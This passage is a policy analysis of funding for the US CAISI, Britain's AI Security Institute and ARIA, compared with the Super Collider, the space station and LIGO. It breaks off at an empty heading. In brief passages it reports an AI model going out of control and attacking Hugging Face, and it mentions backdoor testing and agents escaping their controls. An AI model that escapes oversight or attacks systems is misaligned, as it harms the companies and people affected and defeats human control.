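Authorised sums often exceed appropriations, as they have in fusion research, but this one is $7 million below the administration's request for 2027. If it became law unchanged, opponents of a larger appropriation could cite it as the level Congress considered right. House rules also let a member object to an appropriation above the authorised level, though the House often waives them.

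Obernolte was still discussing the sum at the July hearing, where he said CAISI would really need closer to $100 million a year. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Two attempts at a price

The Institute for Progress worked out two annual budgets for CAISI, $26 million for a "limited" centre and $84 million for an "equipped" one. It listed the tasks in the Action Plan and in Lutnick's announcement, then estimated how many people each would need. It spoke to organisations that test AI models and checked its figures against staffing at similar bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute, which has almost six times CAISI's funding.

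It estimated that each employee would cost about $350,000 a year, which is a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs. It added 10% for overheads, then added 10% of the new total for contracts and grants and 8% of the same total for computing. For the equipped centre, these proportions imply about 185 staff and $5.7 million of computing. The computing figure looks unreliable, because testers have to try many combinations of prompts and tools to get a model's best performance. If computing cost five times as much, the total would be about $107 million.

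Assuming lower salaries would reduce the total. The 34 posts in NIST's request pay about $146,000 on average, and at that rate the same method gives $63 million instead of $84 million. But Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told the July hearing that people with these skills could easily earn more in the private sector, so budgeting for lower salaries may just leave more posts empty.

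The limited centre would run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, but it could do little to help AI companies protect their technology from theft. The administration's request is within $1 million of this version's cost.

The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 proposal, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, estimates that a different kind of institution would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Besides testing models, this centre would warn the President about AI emergencies and run a computing site secure enough to hold companies' model weights. The site might need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, very few by industry standards. Protecting them from a foreign intelligence service is the expensive part, and the proposal cites a consultancy's finding that no existing data centre is secure enough.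 The government would therefore need new security research before it could build the site.

| Proposal | Cost per year | Set-up cost | First five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363, as approved in committee | $20 million | – | $100 million |
| Institute for Progress, limited | $26 million | – | $130 million |
| Administration's 2027 request, if repeated | $27 million | – | $135 million |
| Institute for Progress, equipped | $84 million | – | $420 million |
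| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million | – | $500 million |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million | $155–275 million | $490 million to $1.05 billion |

Much of the tenfold spread in the last column comes from disagreement about what CAISI should do, so better accounting would not remove it. Both organisations want a bigger centre and added up the cost of people and equipment, but neither estimated how much safer each extra $10 million would make the country. Such an estimate may be impossible for some tasks. The Institute for Progress describes testing for backdoors, hidden instructions that make a model misbehave on a signal, as an open research problem on which CAISI could employ many more people before the benefits diminished. It kept its estimate low because it judged that researchers outside government can do much of this work, and a different judgement would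 give a different budget.

### Who wants a larger centre

Support for CAISI comes from both parties and from groups that agree on little else. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and 25 other organisations asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and CAISI. The signatories included Carnegie Mellon University, the software company Workday, the consumer group Public Knowledge and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. They argued that good measurement would build public trust in AI and keep America ahead. None of the largest AI developers signed in its own name. On the right, *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in the free-market Manhattan Institute's City Journal, backed CAISI's focus and called for more capacity. Kratsios told the July hearing that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources".

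This support is broad, but it isn't the kind that usually protects a research budget. Only $0.8 million of the requested increase is for grants, so few universities would notice if Congress refused the increase.

Events in 2026 gave the supporters better arguments. In the spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks without human help. The Institute for Progress says the government was caught unprepared, with the White House hurriedly setting up a task force, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve calling in bank chiefs, and the agency that defends critical infrastructure still lacking access to Mythos weeks later. The $27 million request predates these events, and the institute argues that it is now too small.

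On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Obernolte cited the attack at the hearing the next day as proof that CAISI's work was urgent. Until then, supporters had mostly talked about possible future threats and competition with China.

The incident strengthened the case for acting soon but did little to settle the amount of funding, which Obernolte had proposed setting at $100 million a month before the incident. It also doesn't show that a better-funded CAISI would have prevented the attack, since AI companies have no legal duty to follow its advice. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that nothing might happen for a while, until a frightening event produced sudden interest in strengthening the centre. Voters' interest in flood control after Hurricane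 Katrina faded within two years, so supporters may not have long to secure an appropriation before this year's alarm fades.

### The halt on publishing

Transformer reported that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. An executive order on 2 June had required the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House in a letter to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

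The halt weakens CAISI's case for funding. NIST promised Congress published reports in return for the increase, and eight reports that nobody outside government can read would miss that target. The halt also makes it harder for outsiders to tell what the centre achieves. Transformer reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, in the safety documents for their latest models, credited Britain's institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have reported some privately, but a member of Congress comparing the two institutes would not know.

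Secrecy is sometimes justified, however. A detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help criminals do the same. Congress funds plenty of classified work, and NIST could brief the appropriations committees in private and publish summaries. But CAISI would then be competing with the National Security Agency, which has much more money and long experience of secret work, and an appropriator could reasonably ask why the government needs both. CAISI's best answer is that it can work openly with companies and outside researchers, but the halt restricts that work.

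### Doubts about a bigger budget

The 29–0 vote suggests little hostility to CAISI on the House Science Committee. The more serious doubt is whether extra money would achieve much. Transformer argues that CAISI lacks authority and influence as well as funds. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the administration imposed export controls on them, but its findings apparently had little effect on the decision, which senior officials and business leaders were fighting over. In April the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job. A larger appropriation would not have prevented either outcome. A law defining CAISI's duties might help more, which is a reason to pass H.R. 9363 even at $20 million. Bullock thought that sum would let the centre do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better".

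It is also unclear how fast NIST can spend money. In fiscal 2025 it had $51 million for AI work of all kinds but committed only $38.2 million. The year was unusual because the government ran on stopgap funding throughout, and the uncommitted money did not expire. Still, an agency that left a quarter of its AI budget uncommitted would struggle to spend ten times CAISI's present appropriation well in a single year.

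Money for CAISI may also come at the expense of other security work. The administration's request would cut NIST's cybersecurity and privacy programme by $4.5 million while expanding CAISI. The Institute for Progress suggests that NIST could shift more of its existing research money to the centre if Congress does not act, which would leave even less for the other laboratories. Some lawmakers are also unsure whether CAISI belongs in the Department of Commerce, because the department's job of promoting business could conflict with safety. They have discussed the departments of Energy, War and State as alternatives. Building an expensive secure site before settling that question would be risky.

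Raising the budget in steps would address several of these objections. The Federation of American Scientists proposed a five-year authorisation with milestones and a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, after three years. The more cautious H.R. 9363 orders a study of whether CAISI should move and whether it needs more money and authority, but keeps authorised funding at $20 million a year until 2032.

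## Britain's AI Security Institute and ARIA

Britain's AI Security Institute does much the same work as CAISI, and neither has its own law. The institute has kept its funding through two changes of prime minister and is about to get more. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds riskier research in many fields, has its own law, and ministers cannot easily close it before 2032. One of its projects is an attempt to prove mathematically that an AI system will behave safely.

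### Four names in two years

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and ministers wanted the taskforce to make them safe and help public services use them. Within months it was concentrating on safety, and by September it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce. That November, at a summit of governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park, Sunak made it a lasting body called the AI Safety Institute.

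The £100 million was start-up money, not an annual budget. When the government launched the institute, it promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it needed that much. The promise ran well past the next election and past any budget the Treasury had set, so it was only a statement of intent.

Labour won the election of July 2024 and kept the institute. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work to crime and national security, leaving out bias and free speech. They had also talked of making it an independent body by law, but never did. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, noted that Britain still has no legislation on the safety of the most advanced AI and that the institute is not a regulator.

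Labour changed its leader in July 2026, and the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) put the institute in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Burnham did not need an act of Parliament to move it because the institute is only a directorate, an internal unit of a department.

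### Which years the money covers

The June 2025 spending review gave the institute £240 million as part of a £2 billion package for AI (Civil Service World, *Spending Review*), which runs from 2026–27 to 2029–30 (Barker, 2025, *Spending Review*). This averages £60 million a year for four years. The institute had been advertising a budget of £66 million a year, so the settlement was closer to a small cut than to the major commitment ministers presented.

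The real increase came sixteen months later, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, promised an "additional £120 million" for the institute. The Budget confirmed it four days later. Neither the announcement nor *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026), a newspaper account of the speech, specifies which years the money covers. If the government spreads it over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute will have about £100 million a year until March 2030. If the government spends it in two years, the institute's budget will double to £120 million and then halve in 2029–30, a much larger funding cliff than CAISI's.

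| Announced | Recipient | Amount | Years covered | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | £100 million | Start-up money, no yearly breakdown | – |
| June 2025 | AI Security Institute | £240 million | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £60 million |
| October 2026 | AI Security Institute | £120 million extra | Not stated | £40 million if spread over three years |
| March 2020 | ARIA | £800 million | First five years | £160 million |
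| June 2025 | ARIA | At least £1 billion | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | At least £250 million |

The timing of the extra money fits the pattern of budgets growing after disasters and scares. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the announcement to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. The same Budget created several new bodies with related jobs. Koopman lists a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI agents that escape their controls, and a £70 million centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. These bodies will probably try to hire some of the same people as the institute, and they will compete with it for money at the next spending review.

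### What a four-year budget makes possible

A researcher considering a move from an AI company to the institute knows the job is funded until 2030, which matters because the institute pays less. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) nevertheless lists recruitment among the institute's successes, along with the dozens of vulnerabilities it has found by testing models before release. The long budget does not fully explain the recruitment, since the institute hired many of its best-known staff before 2025, when its funding was less certain. The chance to examine unreleased models probably attracted them too.

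A longer budget also makes computing easier to buy. Cloud companies charge less per hour to customers who reserve chips for several years, but a manager who knows only next year's budget can't safely sign such a contract. The institute has priority access to the government's AI supercomputers, and the 2025 review funded a twentyfold expansion of that network.

A longer budget also makes grants to outside researchers more dependable. Many US agencies pay for a three-year grant in yearly instalments, and the second and third depend on what Congress votes later. A British department usually charges each year's payment to that year's budget too, so a £3 million grant over three years uses about £1 million of the first year's budget. But the institute already has a planned budget for the later payments. Paying yearly lets it start more projects than paying up front would, though each one commits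 part of its later budgets.

The AI Security Institute's largest grant scheme is the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. The institute launched it in July 2025 with £15 million from public, charitable and commercial partners. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, and some come with computing time. By February 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the institute had chosen the first 60 projects. The projects draw on fields as different as economics, cognitive science and the theory of computation, because nobody knows which will help.

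Most of these projects could fail without making the whole scheme a mistake. The institute acknowledges that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Sharing the cost lets public money fund more research and partly protects the project if ministers cut the institute's budget. But the partners include Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models the institute tests. The institute chooses the projects itself, and a few million pounds is trivial to either company, so the money is unlikely to buy favourable test results, but it could still make the institute reluctant to fund work its partners would dislike.

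The institute depends on the companies far more for access to their models. It has no legal power to demand a model before release, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think voluntary access is under threat. If the companies stopped cooperating, the institute could still test models after release, but it could no longer get flaws fixed beforehand, even with a larger budget. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of statutory access as one of ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. A law requiring access would also help protect the institute's budget, because a minister would find it awkward to cut the staff needed to carry out a legal duty.

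### What can still change the budget

The four-year figure becomes less useful as the settlement nears its end. A three-year grant that starts in April 2027 would end just within the settlement, but one that starts a year later would run past it. The government addresses this by holding a spending review every two years, so that a new plan begins before the old one ends. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) confirms that the next review is due in 2027. Because the plans overlap by a year, that review can also revise day-to-day budgets already set for 2028–29.

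A new government can drop its predecessor's promises. In August 2024, a month after taking office, Labour shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying nobody had budgeted for them. Ten months later it revived the Edinburgh machine, with a new commitment that the law firm Pinsent Masons puts at up to £750 million. Researchers will get a similar computer, but anyone who had planned work around the original lost at least a year.

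Burnham made a comparable change without an election when he scrapped the government's digital identity scheme within days of becoming prime minister, as Ball reported in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026). The institute survived, and its move to the Cabinet Office brought it closer to him. In September its new vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to his AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). That closeness helps the institute while the prime minister cares about AI security, but it could make the institute look like a predecessor's pet project to a prime minister who doesn't.

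The move also put the institute's funding in the Cabinet Office's budget, which is far smaller than the old science department's. Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* reported that the science department was due to spend £16.5 billion in 2028–29. With a budget that size, officials could cover a £10 million shortfall at the institute by delaying something else. The Cabinet Office has less to spare and fewer other programmes to cut when the Treasury asks for savings. Departments can generally move money between their own programmes, and the institute has no legal claim to its £240 million if ministers decide to spend it on something else.

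Ministers can also attach new conditions to money they have already promised. In 2024 the government announced in *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower* that it would double funding for the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to £100 million, with the new money spread over five years. In July 2025 the science secretary told the Turing to concentrate on defence and security and warned that he might review its longer-term funding. Its chief executive resigned that September.

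### ARIA's protection in law

ARIA began as an idea of Dominic Cummings, then chief adviser to Prime Minister Boris Johnson. Cummings wanted a British version of DARPA, the American defence research agency, which gives expert managers large budgets and wide freedom. The government promised £800 million in March 2020, before deciding what the agency would work on. A committee of MPs called the plan "a brand in search of a product". Cummings left the government that November, but Parliament still passed the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act in February 2022.

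Under the Act, ARIA may give particular weight to the possible benefits of research that carries a high risk of failure. Its managers can cite this provision when an auditor or MP asks why a project produced nothing. Ministers can give ARIA instructions on national security, but otherwise have little say in which projects it chooses. ARIA is also exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public request official documents. The government argued that answering requests would distract a small staff. Critics replied that an agency allowed to lose public money on failed projects should have to be more open than other agencies.

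The Act also bars ministers from dissolving ARIA for the first ten years, and afterwards they would need Parliament's approval. The government chose ten years because high-risk research takes a long time to produce results and a new minister might otherwise judge the agency on its first few failures. A later Parliament could still repeal the Act, but ministers would have to pass a bill in public.

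However, the Act does not guarantee ARIA any money. It lets ministers decide whether to give the agency grants and how much to give. A hostile government could obey the law while keeping ARIA open with only a few staff and no new projects. So far governments have been generous. The 2025 review's sum of at least £1 billion raises ARIA's average funding from £160 million to at least £250 million a year. The £160 million average overstates early spending, because a new agency takes time to hire people and choose projects.

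ARIA hires programme directors for a few years at a time and gives each of them tens of millions of pounds to pursue one ambitious goal. A director can stop funding a team that makes poor progress and move the money to another. These decisions face less of the political pressure that kept the Clinch River reactor funded, because most of ARIA's contracts are small and no constituency depends on them.

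### Safeguarded AI, an uncertain bet

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million. Its founding director, David Dalrymple (known as davidad), set out to give AI systems the kind of safety case that engineers expect of a nuclear plant or an airliner. He wanted a mathematical argument that a system would be safe in every situation within stated limits, whereas ordinary testing can show only that it behaved well in the situations tested.

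For example, an AI system might help balance an electricity grid. Experts first write a mathematical model of the grid, including how demand, weather and equipment failures might vary. They then state what counts as safe, such as a less than one-in-a-million chance of a blackout in a given week. The AI proposes a plan for running the grid, with a proof that the plan meets the limit if the model is right. A separate program, simple enough for people to trust, checks the proof. If the check fails, or if the real grid behaves differently from the model, a simpler and more cautious controller takes over.

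With this design, nobody has to understand or trust the AI that made the plan, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. But the proof doesn't cover hazards that the experts left out of their model of the grid, such as an attacker who has learned to imitate the sensors. Engineers can model a grid using decades of data and well-tested equations, but nobody can yet define harm precisely for a chatbot that gives medical advice or writes software for strangers, or model how people will react to it. Supporters reply that guarantees for power grids, factories and critical software would be worth having even if the method never works for chatbots.

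ARIA divided the work into three parts: mathematical languages and tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning systems that could use those tools, and trials in industries such as energy and telecommunications. It planned to give £18 million to a single new organisation for the machine learning part, but dropped that plan in late 2025. General-purpose AI models were improving so quickly that a specialised laboratory no longer looked necessary, and ARIA put more effort into the tools that would let people use such models safely.

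ARIA changed course much faster than Congress did with Clinch River, partly because it had not yet built the laboratory and there were no employees or local politicians to defend it. The change wasted months of work by people preparing bids. The decision does not show that the original idea was wrong or that the new one is right, and it is too early to know whether £59 million will produce a method that industry uses.

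### How steady the British system is

The British system has spared the institute continuing resolutions and shutdowns, and the institute survived a change of ruling party. In the same period, CAISI received a flat $10 million a year and a temporary loan. The institute's £60 million is worth about $80 million.

Three years is a short record, though. Even a programme with an 80% chance of renewal each year would have a 51% chance of lasting three years. Those years were also unusually favourable, because governments were becoming more worried about AI. The Treasury has not yet had to choose between the institute and hospitals during severe cuts, and ministers have not had to decide whether to keep supporting the institute after an embarrassing failure.

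Ministers say they expect to wait for results. Kendall (2025), then the science secretary, wrote in a letter to MPs that the benefits of research can take decades to appear and are often indirect and widely spread. She also cited her department's estimate that each £1 of public spending on civil research brings £8 in net benefits in the long run. That estimate is an average for all fields, so the Treasury could accept it and still doubt that AI security research earns a similar return.

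The most serious doubt is that the rules that spare British researchers a late budget also leave them with little protection from a chancellor who wants to cut their funding. By long-standing rule, only ministers can propose public spending, so MPs can vote to reduce a department's budget but not to raise it. They vote on broad totals for each department, and the institute is a very small part of one. In fiscal 2026 the US Congress refused most of the science cuts that the administration wanted. To do the same in Britain, MPs of the governing party would have to defeat their own government on its spending plans.

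MPs have informal influence, and in 2025 a revolt by Labour members forced ministers to abandon most of a planned cut to disability benefits. But that cut affected people in every constituency, while few voters would notice a smaller AI Security Institute. Committees can also publicise a cut, but the committee behind *Guardrails for growth* examines the spending of the new business and science department, and the institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office.

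British research has already lost funding because it went unspent. The 2021 spending review set aside money for Britain to rejoin the European Union's research programme, but a dispute over Northern Ireland delayed the agreement. In early 2023 the Treasury took back £1.6 billion that the science department had not spent. That was more than four times the total the government has promised the institute since 2025. Scientists and MPs protested, but Parliament approved the revised budget. An institute that receives £120 million faster than it can hire people to use it would face the same risk.

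The next general election must take place by August 2029. Whoever wins will control the last months of the institute's current funding settlement. To close ARIA, they would have to wait until 2032 or ask Parliament to change the law.

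## The Super Collider, the space station and LIGO

In the early 1990s Congress had to decide whether to keep funding three large science projects that were many years from producing results. In October 1993 it cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, with about a fifth of the work done. Four months earlier, a proposal to end the space station had failed by one vote, and the station has had a crew since 2000. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO), which many astronomers opposed, was funded and in 2015 made a discovery that won a Nobel Prize. All three projects relied on annual appropriations, so budget rules alone can't explain why they fared so differently.

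### The collider loses its supporters

The Super Collider would have sent two beams of protons in opposite directions around a 54-mile underground ring and smashed them together. The collisions would have had almost three times the energy of those in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the European machine near Geneva that later found the Higgs boson. President Reagan approved the project in January 1987, at an estimated cost of about $4.4 billion.

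At that point nobody knew where the collider would go. Twenty-five states offered sites, and their members of Congress could all hope for thousands of jobs. In November 1988 the Department of Energy chose Waxahachie, near Dallas, which ended that hope for the other twenty-four states. Members from Kansas, New York and Ohio later led the campaign to cancel the project.

The House continued to support the collider at first, however. In May 1990, eighteen months after the choice of site, it passed an authorisation by 309 votes to 109, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. Voting for an authorisation was an easy way to show support, and the bill never became law. In 1991, the House rejected a proposal to cancel the project by 251 votes to 165.

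The collider's estimated cost kept rising. *Looking Back* (1993), a review by the American Institute of Physics, reports that technical problems threatened to add 30% to the cost in 1989. A senior official said then that the government would build the collider for $5.9 billion or not at all. By June 1992 the estimate was $8.3 billion, and in 1993 the energy secretary put it at just under $11 billion. Part of the last increase came from President Clinton's plan to spread construction over three more years, which would lower the annual cost but raise the total because the laboratory would have to pay its staff for longer.

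The government had expected other countries to share the cost. Texas promised $1 billion, but no foreign government made a large contribution. *Tunnel Visions* (University of Chicago Press), a history of the project by Michael Riordan, Lillian Hoddeson and Adrienne Kolb, describes how American physicists promoted the collider as a way to keep their lead in the field. That gave Japan and Europe little reason to pay for it, and Europe was already planning the LHC.

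Officials also could not show House critics a system that accurately tracked the laboratory's spending, and Congress's auditors published a report called "Super Collider is Over Budget and Behind Schedule". Senator Malcolm Wallop, who supported the project, said that most politicians could not understand the physics, so small sums spent on scandalous things were about the only part they could grasp.

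In June 1992 the House voted to cancel the collider, but the Senate restored the money. In June 1993 the House voted to cancel it again, by a much larger margin, and on 30 September the Senate voted 57 to 42 to continue. Senior members of both chambers' appropriations committees then kept the collider's critics out of the talks and negotiated a joint bill that funded it in full. Many House members resented this, and on 19 October the House sent the bill back with instructions to end the project. Two days later the negotiators gave in.

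By then the project had cost about $2 billion and crews had dug 11 miles of the main tunnel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Terminating the Super Collider*. The $640 million that Congress had meant for another year of construction went towards closing the project down. The Senate had supported the collider almost to the end, but one determined chamber can stop a project that needs both to approve new money every year.

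### The station survives by one vote

The space station had an even worse record on cost. When Reagan proposed it in 1984, NASA estimated it would cost $8 billion. By April 1992 the price was $30 billion and NASA had not launched any of it.

In early 1993 Clinton ordered NASA to design a smaller station, and a panel led by Charles Vest, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviewed the options. In June Clinton chose a scaled-back version, which the press priced at $25 billion. Days later, on 23 June, Representative Tim Roemer of Indiana proposed ending the programme. His amendment lost 216 to 215. George Brown, who chaired the House science committee and supported the station, told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that he had expected a margin closer to 20.

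That vote was on an authorisation. Five days later, after heavy lobbying by NASA and the White House, the station won the appropriation vote by 24 votes. According to AIP's *Excerpts from House Debate on Space Station Appropriations* (1993), Louis Stokes, who chaired the subcommittee that funded NASA, said he would back the station only if the agency immediately adopted the Vest panel's management changes.

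Contracts also helped the station. NASA had divided the work among field centres in several states and three main contractors, who bought parts from many smaller firms. California had a large aerospace industry, and the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that 34 of the state's 52 representatives supported the station in the 28 June vote. Without California, the station's 24-vote margin would have been eight at most.

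But spreading the work made the station harder to build, because every extra centre and contractor added managers and more places where parts made by different teams had to fit together. NASA responded by putting one company, Boeing, in charge of the other two. The arrangement that won votes in Congress probably also contributed to the cost overruns that nearly ended the programme. An agency that spreads contracts to protect a project has to allow for these added costs.

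Russia joined later in 1993. It had long experience of running space stations, and the Clinton administration wanted to keep Russian rocket engineers in peaceful work so they would not sell their skills to hostile governments. In June 1994 the House rejected, by a margin of 123 votes, another attempt to end the station. AIP (1994) credited the redesign, the savings and the agreement with Russia for the larger margin.

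| House vote | To end the project | To continue | Share voting to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collider, 1991 | 165 | 251 | 40% |
| Collider, June 1992 | 232 | 181 | 56% |
| Collider, 24 June 1993 | 280 | 150 | 65% |
| Collider, 19 October 1993 | 282 | 143 | 66% |
| Station, April 1992 | 159 | 254 | 38% |
| Station, 23 June 1993 | 215 | 216 | 50% |
| Station, 28 June 1993 | 196 | 220 | 47% |
| Station, June 1994 | 155 | 278 | 36% |
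| Station, April 1997 | 112 | 305 | 27% |

Roemer kept trying to cut or cancel the station. In 1996 James Sensenbrenner, a Republican opponent, compared his amendment to the annual blooming of Washington's tulips and dogwoods (NASA Watch, *Rep. Tim Roemer's Annual Attempt to Kill or Cripple Space Station*, 1996). The first part of the station reached orbit in November 1998, almost fifteen years after Reagan proposed it.

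### LIGO and the astronomers

Gravitational waves are ripples in space from violent events such as collisions between black holes. LIGO looks for them with two L-shaped detectors with 4-kilometre arms. In each detector, a laser beam splits in two, and the halves travel down separate arms, bounce off mirrors and meet again. A passing wave stretches one arm and squeezes the other by much less than the width of a proton, which puts the returning beams slightly out of step. A passing lorry can also disturb the mirrors, so scientists look for a matching signal in the other detector, which is far away.

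The National Science Foundation (NSF) began paying for early studies of LIGO in 1975. An advisory committee reported in 1984 that the risks were large but that the science justified a substantial investment, according to SpaceNews. Walter Massey, who became the NSF's director in 1991, later told UChicago News that he had been asking for "a machine that you don't know will work" to find something that might not exist.

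Many astronomers opposed LIGO. In March 1991 Tony Tyson, an astrophysicist at AT&T Bell Labs, told the House science committee that the $211 million observatory would not be sensitive enough to detect gravitational waves, and that smaller projects would be a better use of the money. LIGO would be the largest project the NSF had ever funded, so researchers in other fields had reason to fear for their grants. The Scientist's *Notebook* reported that, after a House panel removed the money, Massey blamed scientists for helping to kill the project and called their behaviour "not helpful".

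The objection about sensitivity was reasonable, and Tyson was right about the first version of LIGO, which never detected a wave. The argument about smaller projects assumed that Congress would give them the money it saved, which was far from certain. When Congress cancelled the Super Collider two years later, the project's money for that year went into closing it down.

AIP's *LIGO* (1999) describes how close Congress came to stopping the observatory. In 1990 a House appropriator asked the NSF's director, "What's the great loss?" if nobody built it. Both chambers refused to fund construction, and the NSF got $500,000 to continue research. House appropriators offered $500,000 again in 1991, but the Senate approved the full request of $23.5 million, and the final bill included it.

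In February 1992 Massey announced that the detectors would go to Hanford in Washington state and Livingston in Louisiana. Members of Congress from both areas attended the half-hour briefing, and the speakers spent much of it on the economic benefits. *Why Livingston, Louisiana, and Hanford, Washington*, a conference paper on the history of the decision, argues that the choice was much more complicated than the common account of a deal in the Senate. Physicists spent years looking for sites before the government became involved, and Massey played a key part. The choice gave LIGO local supporters in two states. A year later a House subcommittee chairman asked Massey whether such projects took on "a political life of their own" once they had started, and he said yes.

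LIGO then nearly failed because of its own management. Its leaders quarrelled, and one of the founding scientists, Ronald Drever, lost his place in the project in 1992. Barry Barish, a particle physicist, took over as director in 1994. He had been planning an experiment for the Super Collider, and its cancellation had freed him and many experienced engineers for other work. Barish rewrote the plan and told the NSF that LIGO would cost about 40% more than earlier proposed. The foundation's governing board approved the new plan that November, which cleared the way to release $85 million, according to AIP's *Good News for NSF's Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory* (1994).

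Construction cost almost $300 million. In 1999 the NSF's director praised LIGO for being on time and on budget. It met Barish's budget but exceeded the $211 million that Congress had heard about in 1991.

### A first version that might find nothing

Barish planned LIGO in two stages. The first version would have a chance of detecting a wave, and an upgraded version in the same tunnels and buildings would probably detect one. The NSF therefore knew from the start that years of observation might find nothing, and that this would not mean the project had failed.

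LIGO upgraded its detectors because the expected number of detections grows with the cube of their sensitivity. A gravitational wave weakens in proportion to the distance it has travelled, so a detector ten times as sensitive can detect the same collision from ten times as far away, which makes the volume of space within its range a thousand times as large. Suppose one detectable collision happened within range of the first version every 50 years on average. Four years of observation would then have only about an 8% chance of catching one, while a detector ten times as sensitive would catch about 20 a year.

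The first version of LIGO observed at intervals from 2002 to 2010 and found no gravitational waves. But it reached the sensitivity its designers had promised, which showed that the lasers, mirrors and vacuum system worked. Congress approved money for the upgrade in 2008, before LIGO had detected anything. The upgraded detectors picked up waves from two black holes colliding 1.3 billion light years away on 14 September 2015, just before their first official run was due to begin and 24 years after Congress approved the first construction money.

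Luck also played a part. The physicist Peter Shawhan told APS News (2025) that black holes turned out to be more common than scientists expected. He also thought that a less clear first signal, perhaps from an unknown source, would not have caught the public's imagination. If black hole collisions had been much rarer, the NSF might have had to ask for a third version of LIGO after decades of spending without a discovery.

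Staging lets a research manager promise something measurable when the final result is uncertain. The manager of an AI security programme might first promise a tool that finds backdoors the programme's own researchers have planted in small models, then try it on larger models, and only later look for backdoors that somebody else has hidden. But LIGO's scientists could calculate how much further an upgraded detector would see, whereas AI researchers have no comparable formula for predicting whether a method that works on a small model will work on one a hundred times larger. Success at the first stage is therefore weaker evidence for funding the second than it was at LIGO.

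### The plan to close one site

LIGO still needed annual funding votes after it succeeded. It had detected about 300 collisions by the time the Trump administration proposed, for fiscal 2026, closing one of its two sites and cutting its operating budget from $48 million to $29 million, as Annette Cary reported in *WA senator fighting to save Nobel Prize-winning Tri-Cities observatory*. The cut would have saved 40% of the money but lost much more than 40% of the science, because the remaining American detector would have needed less sensitive ones in Italy and Japan to confirm a signal and locate its source.

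Senator Patty Murray of Washington state, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, added a provision to keep both LIGO sites open, and the committee's report set aside at least $49 million for them (Zhang, 2025, *Where Congress is Splitting from Trump on Science Funding*). The final legislation of January 2026 kept that minimum (Dalal, 2026, *Congress Passes Fiscal Year 2026 Spending Bills for NSF, NASA, and DOE*). A development council near Hanford, which had lobbied for LIGO decades earlier, publicly supported Murray's efforts.

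Other NSF facilities did less well. The White House planned to break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado. *Congress Set to Finalize Science Budgets Rejecting Trump Cuts* (Zhang, 2026) reported that a House committee blocked a Colorado representative's attempt to protect the centre in the same legislation. The state's two senators had held up a larger spending deal in protest. LIGO had a Nobel Prize and a senior appropriator from one of its host states, and it is hard to tell which mattered more.

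The relief ended less than three months later, in April 2026, when the administration again requested $29 million, this time to run both LIGO sites at "reduced tempo", according to NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). In November, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reported that Senate appropriators wanted a modest increase for the NSF as a whole, while House appropriators had backed a 20% cut. LIGO's managers therefore began fiscal 2027 without knowing whether they could afford to run both detectors fully.

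### Comparing the explanations

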